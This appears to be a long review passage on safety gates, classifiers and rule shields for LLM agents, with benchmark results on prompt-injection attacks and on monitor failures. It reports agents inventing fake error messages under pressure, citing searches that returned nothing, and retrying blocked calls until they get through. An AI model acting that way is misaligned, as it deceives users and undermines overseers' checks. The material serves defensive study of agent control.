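Warning the robot at θ = 0.9 gave better results on both measures than stopping it at θ = 0.5, but the robot still behaved unsafely in one run in seven. The checks took less than 50 milliseconds per decision because ProbGuard can calculate the risk of every state in advance.

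The driving tests used Apollo, a system with no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, three of them less than a second before. At θ = 0.7 the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

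### One rule set as gate and reward

The learned part can also be the agent itself. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal rules about tool calls both to check calls before they run and to reward a model during training. Sharing one rule set keeps the checks and the reward consistent, but any mistake in a rule affects both.

For training, they give each rule a weight and score a finished trace by

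compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

An agent that follows most of the procedure therefore earns most of the reward. Because the score is computed from the complete trace, it can include liveness rules, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". The gate can't apply these rules until the run ends, as we would expect from Ray's theorem.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two gates on seven models. The tasks required up to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. One gate blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows the average compliance score.

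| Model | No gate | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved five of the seven models. The two that got slightly worse had the highest scores without a gate. Ending the run left three models below their original scores, because they could no longer recover. Although compliance improved, blocking with a warning raised the average share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points.

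The training experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. On the full benchmark, the trained model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. It also needed 9 calls per task instead of 50. On procedures absent from training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the model had learned more than particular sequences.

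Training thus improved answers far more than gating did, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The trained model was not among the seven, it scored low before training, and it was rewarded partly for correct answers. On one kind of task, which combined nested loops with branching, its score was still zero after training.

The two uses also differ in what they guarantee. A gate that never let a forbidden call through would guarantee compliance with every rule it could check before execution. The gate that helped most models doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can get a forbidden call through by insisting, though the agents rarely did. Training only makes a model more likely to follow the rules, and the trained model, with a compliance score of 0.775, still broke many of them. An operator could train a model and then add a strict gate, which would have fewer calls to block.

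### Fixed rules and classifiers in coding agents

Two widely used coding agents apply fixed rules first and use a model for cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode in Claude Code and made it the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Before that, the program prompted the user to approve most commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. In an experiment, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

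Claude Code first applies the permission rules written by users and administrators. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow the action. Next it approves most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Most remaining actions, including shell commands that match no rule, go to a classifier, a second language model whose instructions are written in ordinary prose.

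Because of this order, a mistake by the classifier can't release an action that a deny rule has blocked. In ShieldAgent and PL-Guard, by contrast, a wrong estimate can change the verdict under any rule that depends on it. An operator of the email assistant could use the same order, with a script enforcing the cap and revocation rules and a classifier handling the personal-data rule.

Allow rules carry the opposite risk, because a command that matches one skips the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let through a destructive argument without the classifier checking it.

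The fixed rules match only the text of a command as the agent writes it. A rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, though both upload code. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a script that inspects the full command.

The classifier also has a `hard_deny` list, whose rules neither the user's wishes nor any exception can override. These rules are written in prose, so one blocks an action only if the classifier recognizes that the action fits it. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule in the permission system instead.

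Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. A quick first stage output only yes or no and erred toward blocking. A second stage reasoned about whatever the first flagged.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorized actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
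| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

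OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and its network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial examples in which agents exceeded their instructions.

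A sandbox doesn't depend on how the agent words a command, so it avoids the weakness of the `git push` rule. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and a model decides on exceptions instead of a person. But once the reviewer approves an action, it runs outside those limits.

Users can also open the sandbox with rules that approve every command that starts with certain text. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed all commands starting with `python`. The reviewer does not see those commands or anything the agent does inside the sandbox, such as deleting the user's work in a folder the agent is allowed to edit.

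## When the rules are vague

A rule can be clear to its author and still reach the agent in the wrong form. With the email assistant, this can happen in four ways. Whoever formalizes the cap rule may drop the words "to any one recipient", which changes its meaning. A rule may be missing because nobody thought to forbid paying Ana through Ben. A rule may depend on a predicate that only a judge can decide, as the personal-data rule does. People may also disagree about what a rule means. Under the rule "be discreet", one manager would let the assistant write that Ana is at a doctor's appointment, and another would not.

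A better translator would fix the cap rule, but it can't determine what discretion requires. The judge would benefit from more labeled examples, though these won't reveal a rule that none of them involve.

### Formulas with the wrong meaning

In the correct version of the cap rule, the day's total for each recipient stays at or below $500. A translator might instead limit each transfer to $500, and the assistant could then send Ana $250 after this morning's $300. Or the translator might add up the transfers to all recipients, and the shield would block a $250 transfer to Ben. Both incorrect formulas are grammatical and block something, so Ray's check for rules that never fire would not catch either mistake.

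*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and identifies translation into formal language as the bottleneck. Its best-known figures come from the Planetarium benchmark, in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into the formal language PDDL. GPT-4o wrote grammatical PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers were equivalent to the reference answer. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

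Translation into temporal logic can show the same gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time. Automatic checks confirmed that 86.2% of its outputs were well-formed, could be satisfied and were not trivially true. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so more than half of all the outputs passed every automatic check but had the wrong meaning.

Other tests produced very different results. In *LTLGuard* (2026), which adds symbolic checks to small models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got the meaning right 78.6% of the time, up from 68.5% without the checks. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe concurrent systems. At best, 26.6% of attempts were grammatical and 8.6% passed a model checker.

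None of these figures measures how often a model would mistranslate a company's cap rule. A PDDL problem describes a starting situation and a goal, not a prohibition. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low.

How accurately a model translates text into a formula depends on the kind of text and how detailed it is. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the situations that a generated formula allows with those that the correct formula allows, where a score of 1 means the two sets are identical. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 on logic puzzles, 0.79 on the researchers' own benchmark and 0.32 on a set of combinatorial problems. On the researchers' benchmark, the average score across all models was 0.46 with detailed descriptions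 and 0.33 with less detailed ones.

Some translators ask the user about ambiguous phrases before writing a formula. According to Dantas and colleagues, this reduces errors in meaning but doesn't eliminate them.

### From a manual to an agent's rules

Anand and colleagues measured how much a weaker translator hurts an agent's performance. They had several models formalize the same manuals for MENTOR, then ran agents under the resulting prompt shields. The table shows the share of company-operations tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

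| Agent | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by GPT-5.5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet | Rules by Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 47% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 64% | 68% | 34% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 | 75% | 79% | 68% | 55% |

The choice of translator affected Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 much more than Gemma 4. The pattern changed on retail tasks, where Claude Sonnet's rules worked about as well as those of Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.5's rules left Llama 3.1 at 9%, compared with 28% under Claude Opus 5's. Anand and colleagues conclude that their method needs a strong model, but a model that translates one manual well may not translate the next one well.

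MENTOR compares its rules with sample traces, which can catch mistakes. But agreement doesn't prove that the rules fit the manual, because the models may share a misreading. If they all take "urgent reason" to include any important meeting, no trace will reveal the mistake. Anand and colleagues point out that human experts also find such formulas hard to write and read.

The second translation happens while the agent runs, when a labeling model turns the user's request and free-text tool results into facts. In the game *Sneaky Sasquatch*, Qwen3 had a success rate of 80% and Gemma 4 had 79% when GPT-4.1 did the labeling. The rates fell to 70% and 62% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and to between 2% and 9% for both agents with five open-weight models that had no special training for labeling, although the formal rules were unchanged. Changing the labeling model made little difference on retail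 tasks, where Qwen3's rate stayed between 35% and 44% and Gemma 4's between 25% and 33%.

A small model can learn the job. Anand and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on GPT-4.1's labels from other sets of tasks. In the game, it did about as well as GPT-4.1 mini (68% versus 60%).

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) also use a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and turn them into policy code. Anand and colleagues object that such deterministic guards can't interpret free-text tool results during a run. A rule about the content of a customer's letter would therefore also need a labeler or a judge.

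### Rules that nobody wrote

LeanGuard denies calls by default, which covers tools that the rule writers forgot. This doesn't help with the payment to Ben, because the assistant has permission to use `transfer` and that payment looks like any other. Gaps in the rules also explain some of the calls that a judge flagged in the LeanGuard tests.

Sample traces reveal a missing rule only if someone thinks of a trace that would break it. Given the rule "no more than $500 to any one recipient", a model will probably generate a test with a second transfer to Ana, but it may never generate one in which Ben receives money and passes it on to her.

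A learned score could detect payments through a third person if its training examples included some. If they didn't, it would still return a number for the payment to Ben, with no sign that it was a guess. A rule-based shield can record that no specific rule applied to a call, so that someone can review those calls and write the missing rule. In this case, the review would happen after Ben had received the money.

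### Misses and false blocks

Even a perfect translation of the personal-data rule would not remove the judge's errors. Suppose the judge scores every email high, medium or low, with the following results.

| Score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of allowed emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 40% of forbidden emails and blocks 5% of allowed ones. If it also blocks medium scores, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 20%. To lower the miss rate to 5%, it must also block a random half of the low-scoring emails, which raises the false-block rate to 60%.

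No other way of using these scores does better. Blocking medium-scoring emails adds half a percentage point to the false-block rate for each point it takes off the miss rate, while blocking low-scoring emails adds eight. The gate should therefore first block emails whose scores are most common among forbidden emails relative to allowed ones, and block the next group only if the miss rate is still too high. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that this order is optimal.

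Ray applies their result to agents. Each miss rate an operator will accept has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these points form a frontier. No wrapper around the judge can get below the frontier if it uses the same information. Rescaling the scores or choosing a better threshold only moves the gate along the frontier or above it.

More information can lower the frontier, and a second judge's score adds information to a gate that had only one. In a small comparison by Ray, the average of three judges' scores ranked a random forbidden item above a random allowed one 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single judge. Ray didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. But judges that read only the email are all limited to the information in it. An email about an invented patient in a training exercise can match one about a real patient word for word, and a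 gate could tell them apart only by checking the patient records.

A judge also has to be able to use the information. In another test, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, who had the authority to give it, and the other followed an instruction from a tool result. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 of the pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and rated the two calls as equally risky in the rest, and a judge with half a billion rated them as equally risky in every pair.

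### Calibrating to a target

An operator usually knows how much risk is acceptable but not which score matches it. Suppose the assistant sends 20 emails per task, and the operator wants at most a 10% chance that any of them reveals personal data. The chance of missing at least one forbidden email is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one, so a miss rate of 0.5% per forbidden email is low enough.

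To calibrate the gate, the operator collects n emails that break the rule, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With τ as the target miss rate, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down

The gate blocks every email that scores at or above the threshold. If a new forbidden email comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places among theirs. The gate lets the email through only if its score is below the k-th lowest example score, and the chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ.

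If k is zero, no score can serve as the threshold, so the gate has to block everything. For τ = 0.5%, k reaches 1 only when n + 1 is at least 200, so the operator needs at least 199 forbidden emails before this method can certify a gate that lets the assistant send any email.

Even 199 examples may not be enough for a useful gate, because the threshold is then the lowest score among them. If the judge gave one example 3 out of 100, perhaps because it didn't recognize the name of a clinic, the gate will block every email that scores 3 or more.

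Ray also describes calibrating on whole tasks. The operator records the lowest score of any forbidden email in each task and sets the threshold from those scores. The target then stays at 10% instead of shrinking to 0.5%, so the formal minimum is nine tasks. This requires the stronger assumption that the recorded tasks as a whole resemble future ones.

Calibrating on forbidden examples limits misses but puts no limit on false blocks, the reverse of the calibration for value-filtered decoding.

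Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 instructions from the benchmark AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The judges received only the text of each instruction, without a tool call or any history. Each calibration used half the data, which left 17 or 18 attackers' goals. A target of 5% requires at least 19, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a target of 10%, the gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

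None of the other judges separated the two groups significantly better than Gemma-2-9B did. The 23 judges and four targets gave 92 gates, of which 24 blocked everything. For another 26, the data supported the claim that the gate met its target, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The other 42 appeared to meet their targets, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

Results were much better when violations were easier to recognize. The next table shows false-block rates from other tests, including one on 60 tool calls that Ray chose to illustrate the assistant's rules and some plainly destructive actions.

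| Judge and test | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, selected tool calls | 58% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, selected tool calls | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks from InjecAgent | 94% | 39% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful tasks from AgentHarm | 32% | 28% | 28% |

The same judge, with the same target of 10%, blocked 3% of allowed items in one test and 94% in another. The InjecAgent test had only 17 allowed items, so its figures are rough. An operator still can't use a judge's reputation or its results on other rules to predict how many ordinary emails it will block under the personal-data rule.

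### When people disagree

All these rates depend on knowing which emails break the rule. Suppose two managers read the same 1,000 emails. The first finds 10 that reveal personal data. The second finds those 10 and another 20, because she counts any mention of a doctor as personal data. A judge that perfectly reproduced the first manager's decisions would miss 67% of the violations by the second's standard. One that perfectly reproduced the second's decisions would wrongly block 2% of the emails the first would allow. Calibration can't remove this disagreement, since it treats one set of labels as correct.

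Something similar may have affected the test of 23 judges. The test counted an instruction as a violation if it was an attacker's goal, whatever it said, and some of those goals look harmless as text. Ray found that models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with the labels. The judges may have been rating how dangerous an instruction sounded rather than where it came from, which determined its label. Ray cautions that the models could also share blind spots, and no group of human annotators has checked the labels.

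People disagree even when they have written criteria. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a check of its study selection in which three of its authors applied the review's criteria to 37 papers. They agreed on 32, which is high agreement by the usual statistical measure. All three, including the author who had originally admitted them, also rejected three papers that were already in the review. These were experts applying their own rules, and an office assistant's rules are rarely written as carefully.

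Before a shield can run, someone has to decide whether "at a doctor's appointment" counts as personal data, and anyone who disagrees can find that decision in the specification. A value function trained on many people's labels learns an average instead. If 60% of them accept an email, its value tends toward 0.6. An unfinished email also gets 0.6 if it has a 60% chance of ending in a way that everyone accepts. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 lets both through, although deciding what the rule covers would settle the first case and waiting for more text would settle the second. Probabilistic logic, as in PL-Guard, can propagate these numbers through a rule, but it can't distinguish disagreement about the rule from uncertainty about how the email will end either.

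### Learning the rule from examples

If nobody can write the rule down, a program can try to infer it. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe a system called SaP that learns several rules at once from texts labeled only as safe or unsafe. It reads the language model's hidden state, and a small trained layer converts this into a list of features f. Training then finds a set of limits of the form

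φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where φₖ holds the weight that rule k gives to each feature, and ξₖ is the most that the weighted sum may reach. A text counts as safe if it stays within every limit.

Suppose one feature measures how clearly an email identifies a person and another measures how much it reveals about someone's health, both from 0 to 1. The limit "identity + health ≤ 1.5" works as a rough personal-data rule. An email that names Ana and her clinic scores 2 and exceeds the limit, while one that only names Ana or only discusses clinics scores 1 and passes.

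SaP also uses the limits to guide the model. Before the model chooses each token, SaP checks whether the hidden state is within the limits and leaves it unchanged if it is. Otherwise, SaP looks for the smallest change that would bring it back within the limits, and the model chooses the token from the changed state.

For each of three chat models, Chen and colleagues trained SaP on examples from the three attacks that worked best against that model, then tested it on nine kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed almost the same.

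Some of the learned limits had a recognizable subject. One reacted mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, although the training labels mentioned neither. This makes SaP easier to inspect than a single score, but people worked out the subjects afterward, and a limit that reacts to bullying doesn't define it. Many limits rarely had any effect. Chen and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they didn't test SaP on agents.

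Any learned rule depends on its labels, and the kind of labeling error matters. In the earlier example, the assistant had written "Ana couldn't come because of an", and the value of "oncology" as the next token was 0.2. If the people who labeled the training emails had made random mistakes 10% of the time, every value would have moved toward 0.5:

learned value = 0.1 + 0.8 × true value

The value of "oncology" would rise to 0.26, and the value of "appointment" would fall from 0.9 to 0.82. Tilting with λ = 2 would then give "oncology" a probability of 43% instead of 36%. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would still remove "oncology".

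Suppose the labelers had consistently treated hospital departments as harmless, so that "oncology" had a learned value of 0.9. Tilting would lower its probability only from 70% to 69%, and the filter would leave it unchanged. The guidance would have almost no effect on the one word that mattered, and a test on emails labeled by the same people would not reveal the problem.

Errors in the values also affect emails and tool calls differently. Suppose an email contains 50 choices between a plain word and a bland one, each equally likely, and the scorer overrates the bland word by 0.02 every time. At λ = 2, the probability of the bland word rises from 50% to 51%, so the average email gains half a bland word, which nobody would notice. When a tool call transfers money, a single token may decide who gets it, and the error isn't spread over other choices.

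### Abrupt and gradual failure

A common argument for guidance is that shields fail abruptly when their rules are wrong, while guidance fails gradually. The mathematics of tilting supports this for individual decisions. A cap mistyped as $50 blocks every $60 transfer, but a small error in a value only shifts some probabilities. The argument doesn't cover guidance that filters tokens by a cutoff, because an error that moves a token's value across the cutoff can restore the token's full original probability.

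Bortolotti and colleagues ran the closest test of wrong rules, though on classifiers instead of agents. They used machine-written formulas to give forbidden answers a probability of zero. This is the exact conditioning described earlier, and it is practical here because each answer is a short list of yes-or-no facts. gpt-oss-120b wrote an exactly correct formula on 16 of 18 tasks.

The wrong formulas written by this model and two others were too strict or too loose. One allowed only 2% of the valid answers. With it, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.11 lower than with the expert's formula. The classifier also scored 0.04 and 0.05 lower with two correct machine-written formulas for the same task, so the strictness may have lowered the score by only about 0.06. The average loss was modest, but the classifier could not give the correct answer in any case where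 the formula excluded it.

On another task, two models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many answers as the correct formula, which lowered the score by only 0.01 and 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned from its training data to avoid the extra answers. An agent that was never trained on the rule has no such protection. A cap that is too high does no harm until the agent tries to send too much, and then the shield doesn't stop it.

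Shields can collapse, as MENTOR did in *Sneaky Sasquatch* when a weaker model supplied the facts. The same change had little effect on retail tasks, so an operator who tested the weaker model only there could easily have concluded that it was good enough.

SaP provides a more direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues used the same learned limits in two ways. Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5% when the limits were used to refuse requests, but only to 63.3% when they were used to steer the model's hidden state. The limits evidently put many ordinary questions on the unsafe side, which lowered the score far more under refusal than under steering. Refusal caused no similar drop with Llama 2 or Qwen2. Steering, however, made Ministral write incoherent text under many of the attacks.

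These results support the argument for one kind of error, in which the boundary wrongly includes harmless cases. A cutoff turns each such mistake into a refusal, while guidance's graded adjustment may leave the answer intact. The results don't show a similar advantage for guidance when the rule is missing or the labels are consistently wrong, because then neither method discourages the harmful action.

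The two also differ in how people find and fix mistakes. If the translated cap wrongly adds up payments to everyone, the user will complain as soon as the assistant can't pay Ben, and a developer can find the faulty line and correct it. If the cap is too loose, nobody complains until money is gone, but the developer can still find the line. If a learned score wrongly rates "oncology" as harmless, no line contains the error. The developer has to work out which training examples caused it, relabel them and retrain the score.

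## What a block does to the rest of the task

An agent still has a task to finish after a shield correctly blocks an action. Suppose the email assistant has sent Ana $300 today, and the cap rule blocks another $250. Advocates of guidance object that the assistant is now stuck because the block offers no alternative. Advocates of shields reply that a good refusal includes an explanation of what is missing, which helps the agent recover. Which side is right depends on how agents respond to refusals, and that varies with the model and the refusal's wording.

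### How agents react to a refusal

Because a refusal becomes part of the prompt, it affects everything the model writes afterward. The assistant may retry the transfer, as the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested often did, or pay Ana through Ben. It may also give up, or tell the user that the money is on its way.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) compared how seven agents react when a search tool refuses. They removed the passages needed to answer a question from a Wikipedia index, so the right response was to admit not knowing. Their search tool returned a short message that it had found nothing reliable, where an ordinary one would return irrelevant passages.

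After the refusal, on average, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that they did not know in 84% of cases, up from 24% with the ordinary tool, and their wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave that response in only 3% of cases. They answered from memory instead, and were right without any supporting passage 39% of the time. Search-R1, a model trained with a reward only for correct answers, searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, the reasoning cited a finding that no search had returned.

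The wording made a large difference for Haiku. It admitted not knowing in 28% of cases with the ordinary tool, 50% when the tool returned only a code for "no result", and 57% when the tool added an explanation. The rate rose to 81% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". The search refusals didn't forbid anything, so answering from memory broke no rule. But an operator who tests a refusal message on one model can't assume another model will react the same way.

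### Same traces, different costs

These reactions make it hard to predict how a gate will affect the rest of the task. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems, A and B. In each, an agent proposes two calls, and the first breaks the rule with probability q. The judge gives every call the same score, so its scores don't separate forbidden calls from allowed ones. If the first call runs, the second is always harmless. Without a gate, A and B therefore produce the same traces, and the judge is equally accurate on both.

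Now suppose an operator adds a gate and accepts no violations at all. The gate has to block the first call every time. In A, the agent responds with a harmless second call, which the gate can allow. In B, the second call breaks the rule with probability p, so the gate has to block that one too. The expected number of false blocks is

A: 1 − q

B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the gate makes 0.8 false blocks per task in A and 1.3 in B. Nobody can predict this difference from unguarded traces and judge scores, because those are identical for the two systems.

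Feedback can also make a gate less safe than it looks. In another of Ray's examples, 40% of first calls get a high score, and 80% of these are forbidden. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of these are forbidden. If the gate blocks only high scores, the estimate from recorded runs is that a forbidden call will get through in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of tasks. But a blocked agent tries again, and its second call always gets a low score, so the gate allows it. 60% of these second calls are forbidden, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and brings the true rate to 36%.

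A gate that stores the first block in memory can apply a stricter standard to the second call. With the rate of unsafe tasks held at 5%, the best gate with memory makes 0.55 false blocks per task, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for the best gate that uses fixed score thresholds.

In general, Ray shows that a gate should block a call when

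λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the call is forbidden, λ is the loss from a miss, and w is the loss from a false block. Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the task after a block, minus the expected loss after letting the call run. If agents respond to blocks with worse proposals, Γ is large, and the gate needs stronger evidence before it blocks.

An evaluation that only replays recorded traces in effect sets Γ to zero. It can measure how often a judge errs on the calls an unguarded agent makes, but not how the task would have continued after a block. If the judge flags harmless runs, for instance, a replay can't show how many of them would have failed once blocked. Live results can also look much worse than replayed ones, as they did for ShieldAgent. Ray therefore asks developers to rerun the same tasks with and without the gate, and to report whether the agent can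 see that a call was blocked.

### Rerunning the tasks with a gate

Ray did this with a Qwen2.5 agent on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The agent ran 949 episodes under each of three conditions. The stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.5, while the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
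|---|---|---|---|
| Calls stopped | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented nearly all the attacks, but it did so by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

About four fifths of the tasks lost under the stricter gate were in the 560 episodes where the agent did office work, such as handling email and calendars. No attack succeeded in these episodes even without a gate, but the stricter gate still stopped 85% of the calls and lowered task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

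A judge that does well on a static test may not help in a live run. None of the 23 judges in Ray's static test was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B. When Gemma-2-9B was used as a gate on banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and lowered task success from 41% to 33%. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could easily be chance.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes outside office work and compared each episode with and without a gate. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can lead the agent to take other actions that let a different attack succeed.

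Some of these differences may be noise, because the model's outputs varied slightly between runs. On the same 389 episodes, 45 attacks on the unguarded agent succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second. Comparing two unguarded runs pair by pair would have shown how many attacks succeed in one run but not the other by chance. The argument about systems A and B is a proof, so it doesn't depend on these counts.

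### Invented obstacles

An agent that can't finish a task and can't explain why may make up a reason. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, 2026) began studying this after a banking agent in a deployment test responded to a user's threat with what they identified as fake error messages. In their controlled experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. A fixed workflow blocked the customer's main request, such as seeing a bill.

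The researchers defined nine levels of pressure, from 0 to 8. From level 4 on, new instructions ruled out honest replies one after another. The agent could no longer share data from its prompt, admit to being an AI, cite bank policy or take back an earlier claim.

The researchers found no invented obstacles in 420 replies at levels 0 to 4. They then ran eight longer sessions of 60 replies each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. The agent invented obstacles in six of the eight, starting between the 11th and the 32nd reply. It did so in 14 of 240 replies at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. In one case, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, although its prompt mentioned only a loading screen.

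These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents lie. The levels build on one another, and the early ones had already permitted "plausible explanations" and suggested excuses of this kind. Level 7 also included examples. All the results come from one 2024 model in unusually long conversations.

The experiment gives better evidence about what prevents fabrication. GPT-4o gave honest replies while they remained available. At level 5, agents in four of five bank departments invented obstacles. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal role made it natural to say it was not authorized to comment. A shield's designer can give every agent a similar honest reply by letting it tell the user that a rule prevents the action.

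It may be important to give the agent the real information early. In six single trials, the researchers added the customer's real balance to the prompt partway through the conversation. The agent used the balance when it had not yet invented anything, and used it only partly after one fabrication. In the four trials with two or more earlier fabrications, it ignored the balance. Six trials can't establish a threshold, but the pattern is plausible because a model's earlier fabrications remain in the prompt and influence what it writes next.

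### Returning guidance with the refusal

*ToolSafe* tests the claim that a good refusal helps. Its judge returns its analysis to the agent as feedback. For comparison, the researchers put the same judge into a system that ends the task when it detects an attack. That system also had an input filter, so the two differ in more than how they respond to an attack. The table shows results on AgentDojo.

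| Agent and response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, end the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, end the task | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback prevented almost as many attacks as ending the task and let the agents complete more of their work. On another benchmark, ASB, more detailed feedback worked better for the Qwen agent. When it received the judge's full analysis, 7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26% when it received only a safety rating. Task success was 58% with the full analysis and 52% with the rating.

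A second group, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), got much worse results with ToolSafe. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, they tested it with other agents on ASB, alongside their own system, TRIAD. TRIAD's judge can tell the agent to proceed, refuse, or update its plan. For an update, the judge describes which part of the plan serves the user and which comes from an attacker, and the agent revises the plan before anything runs. The table shows the share of user tasks that agents completed while attackers planted instructions in tool results.

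| Agent | No guard | ToolSafe | TRIAD with ToolSafe's judge | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 57.7% | 10.1% | 30.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.4% | not reported | 52.3% | 72.8% |
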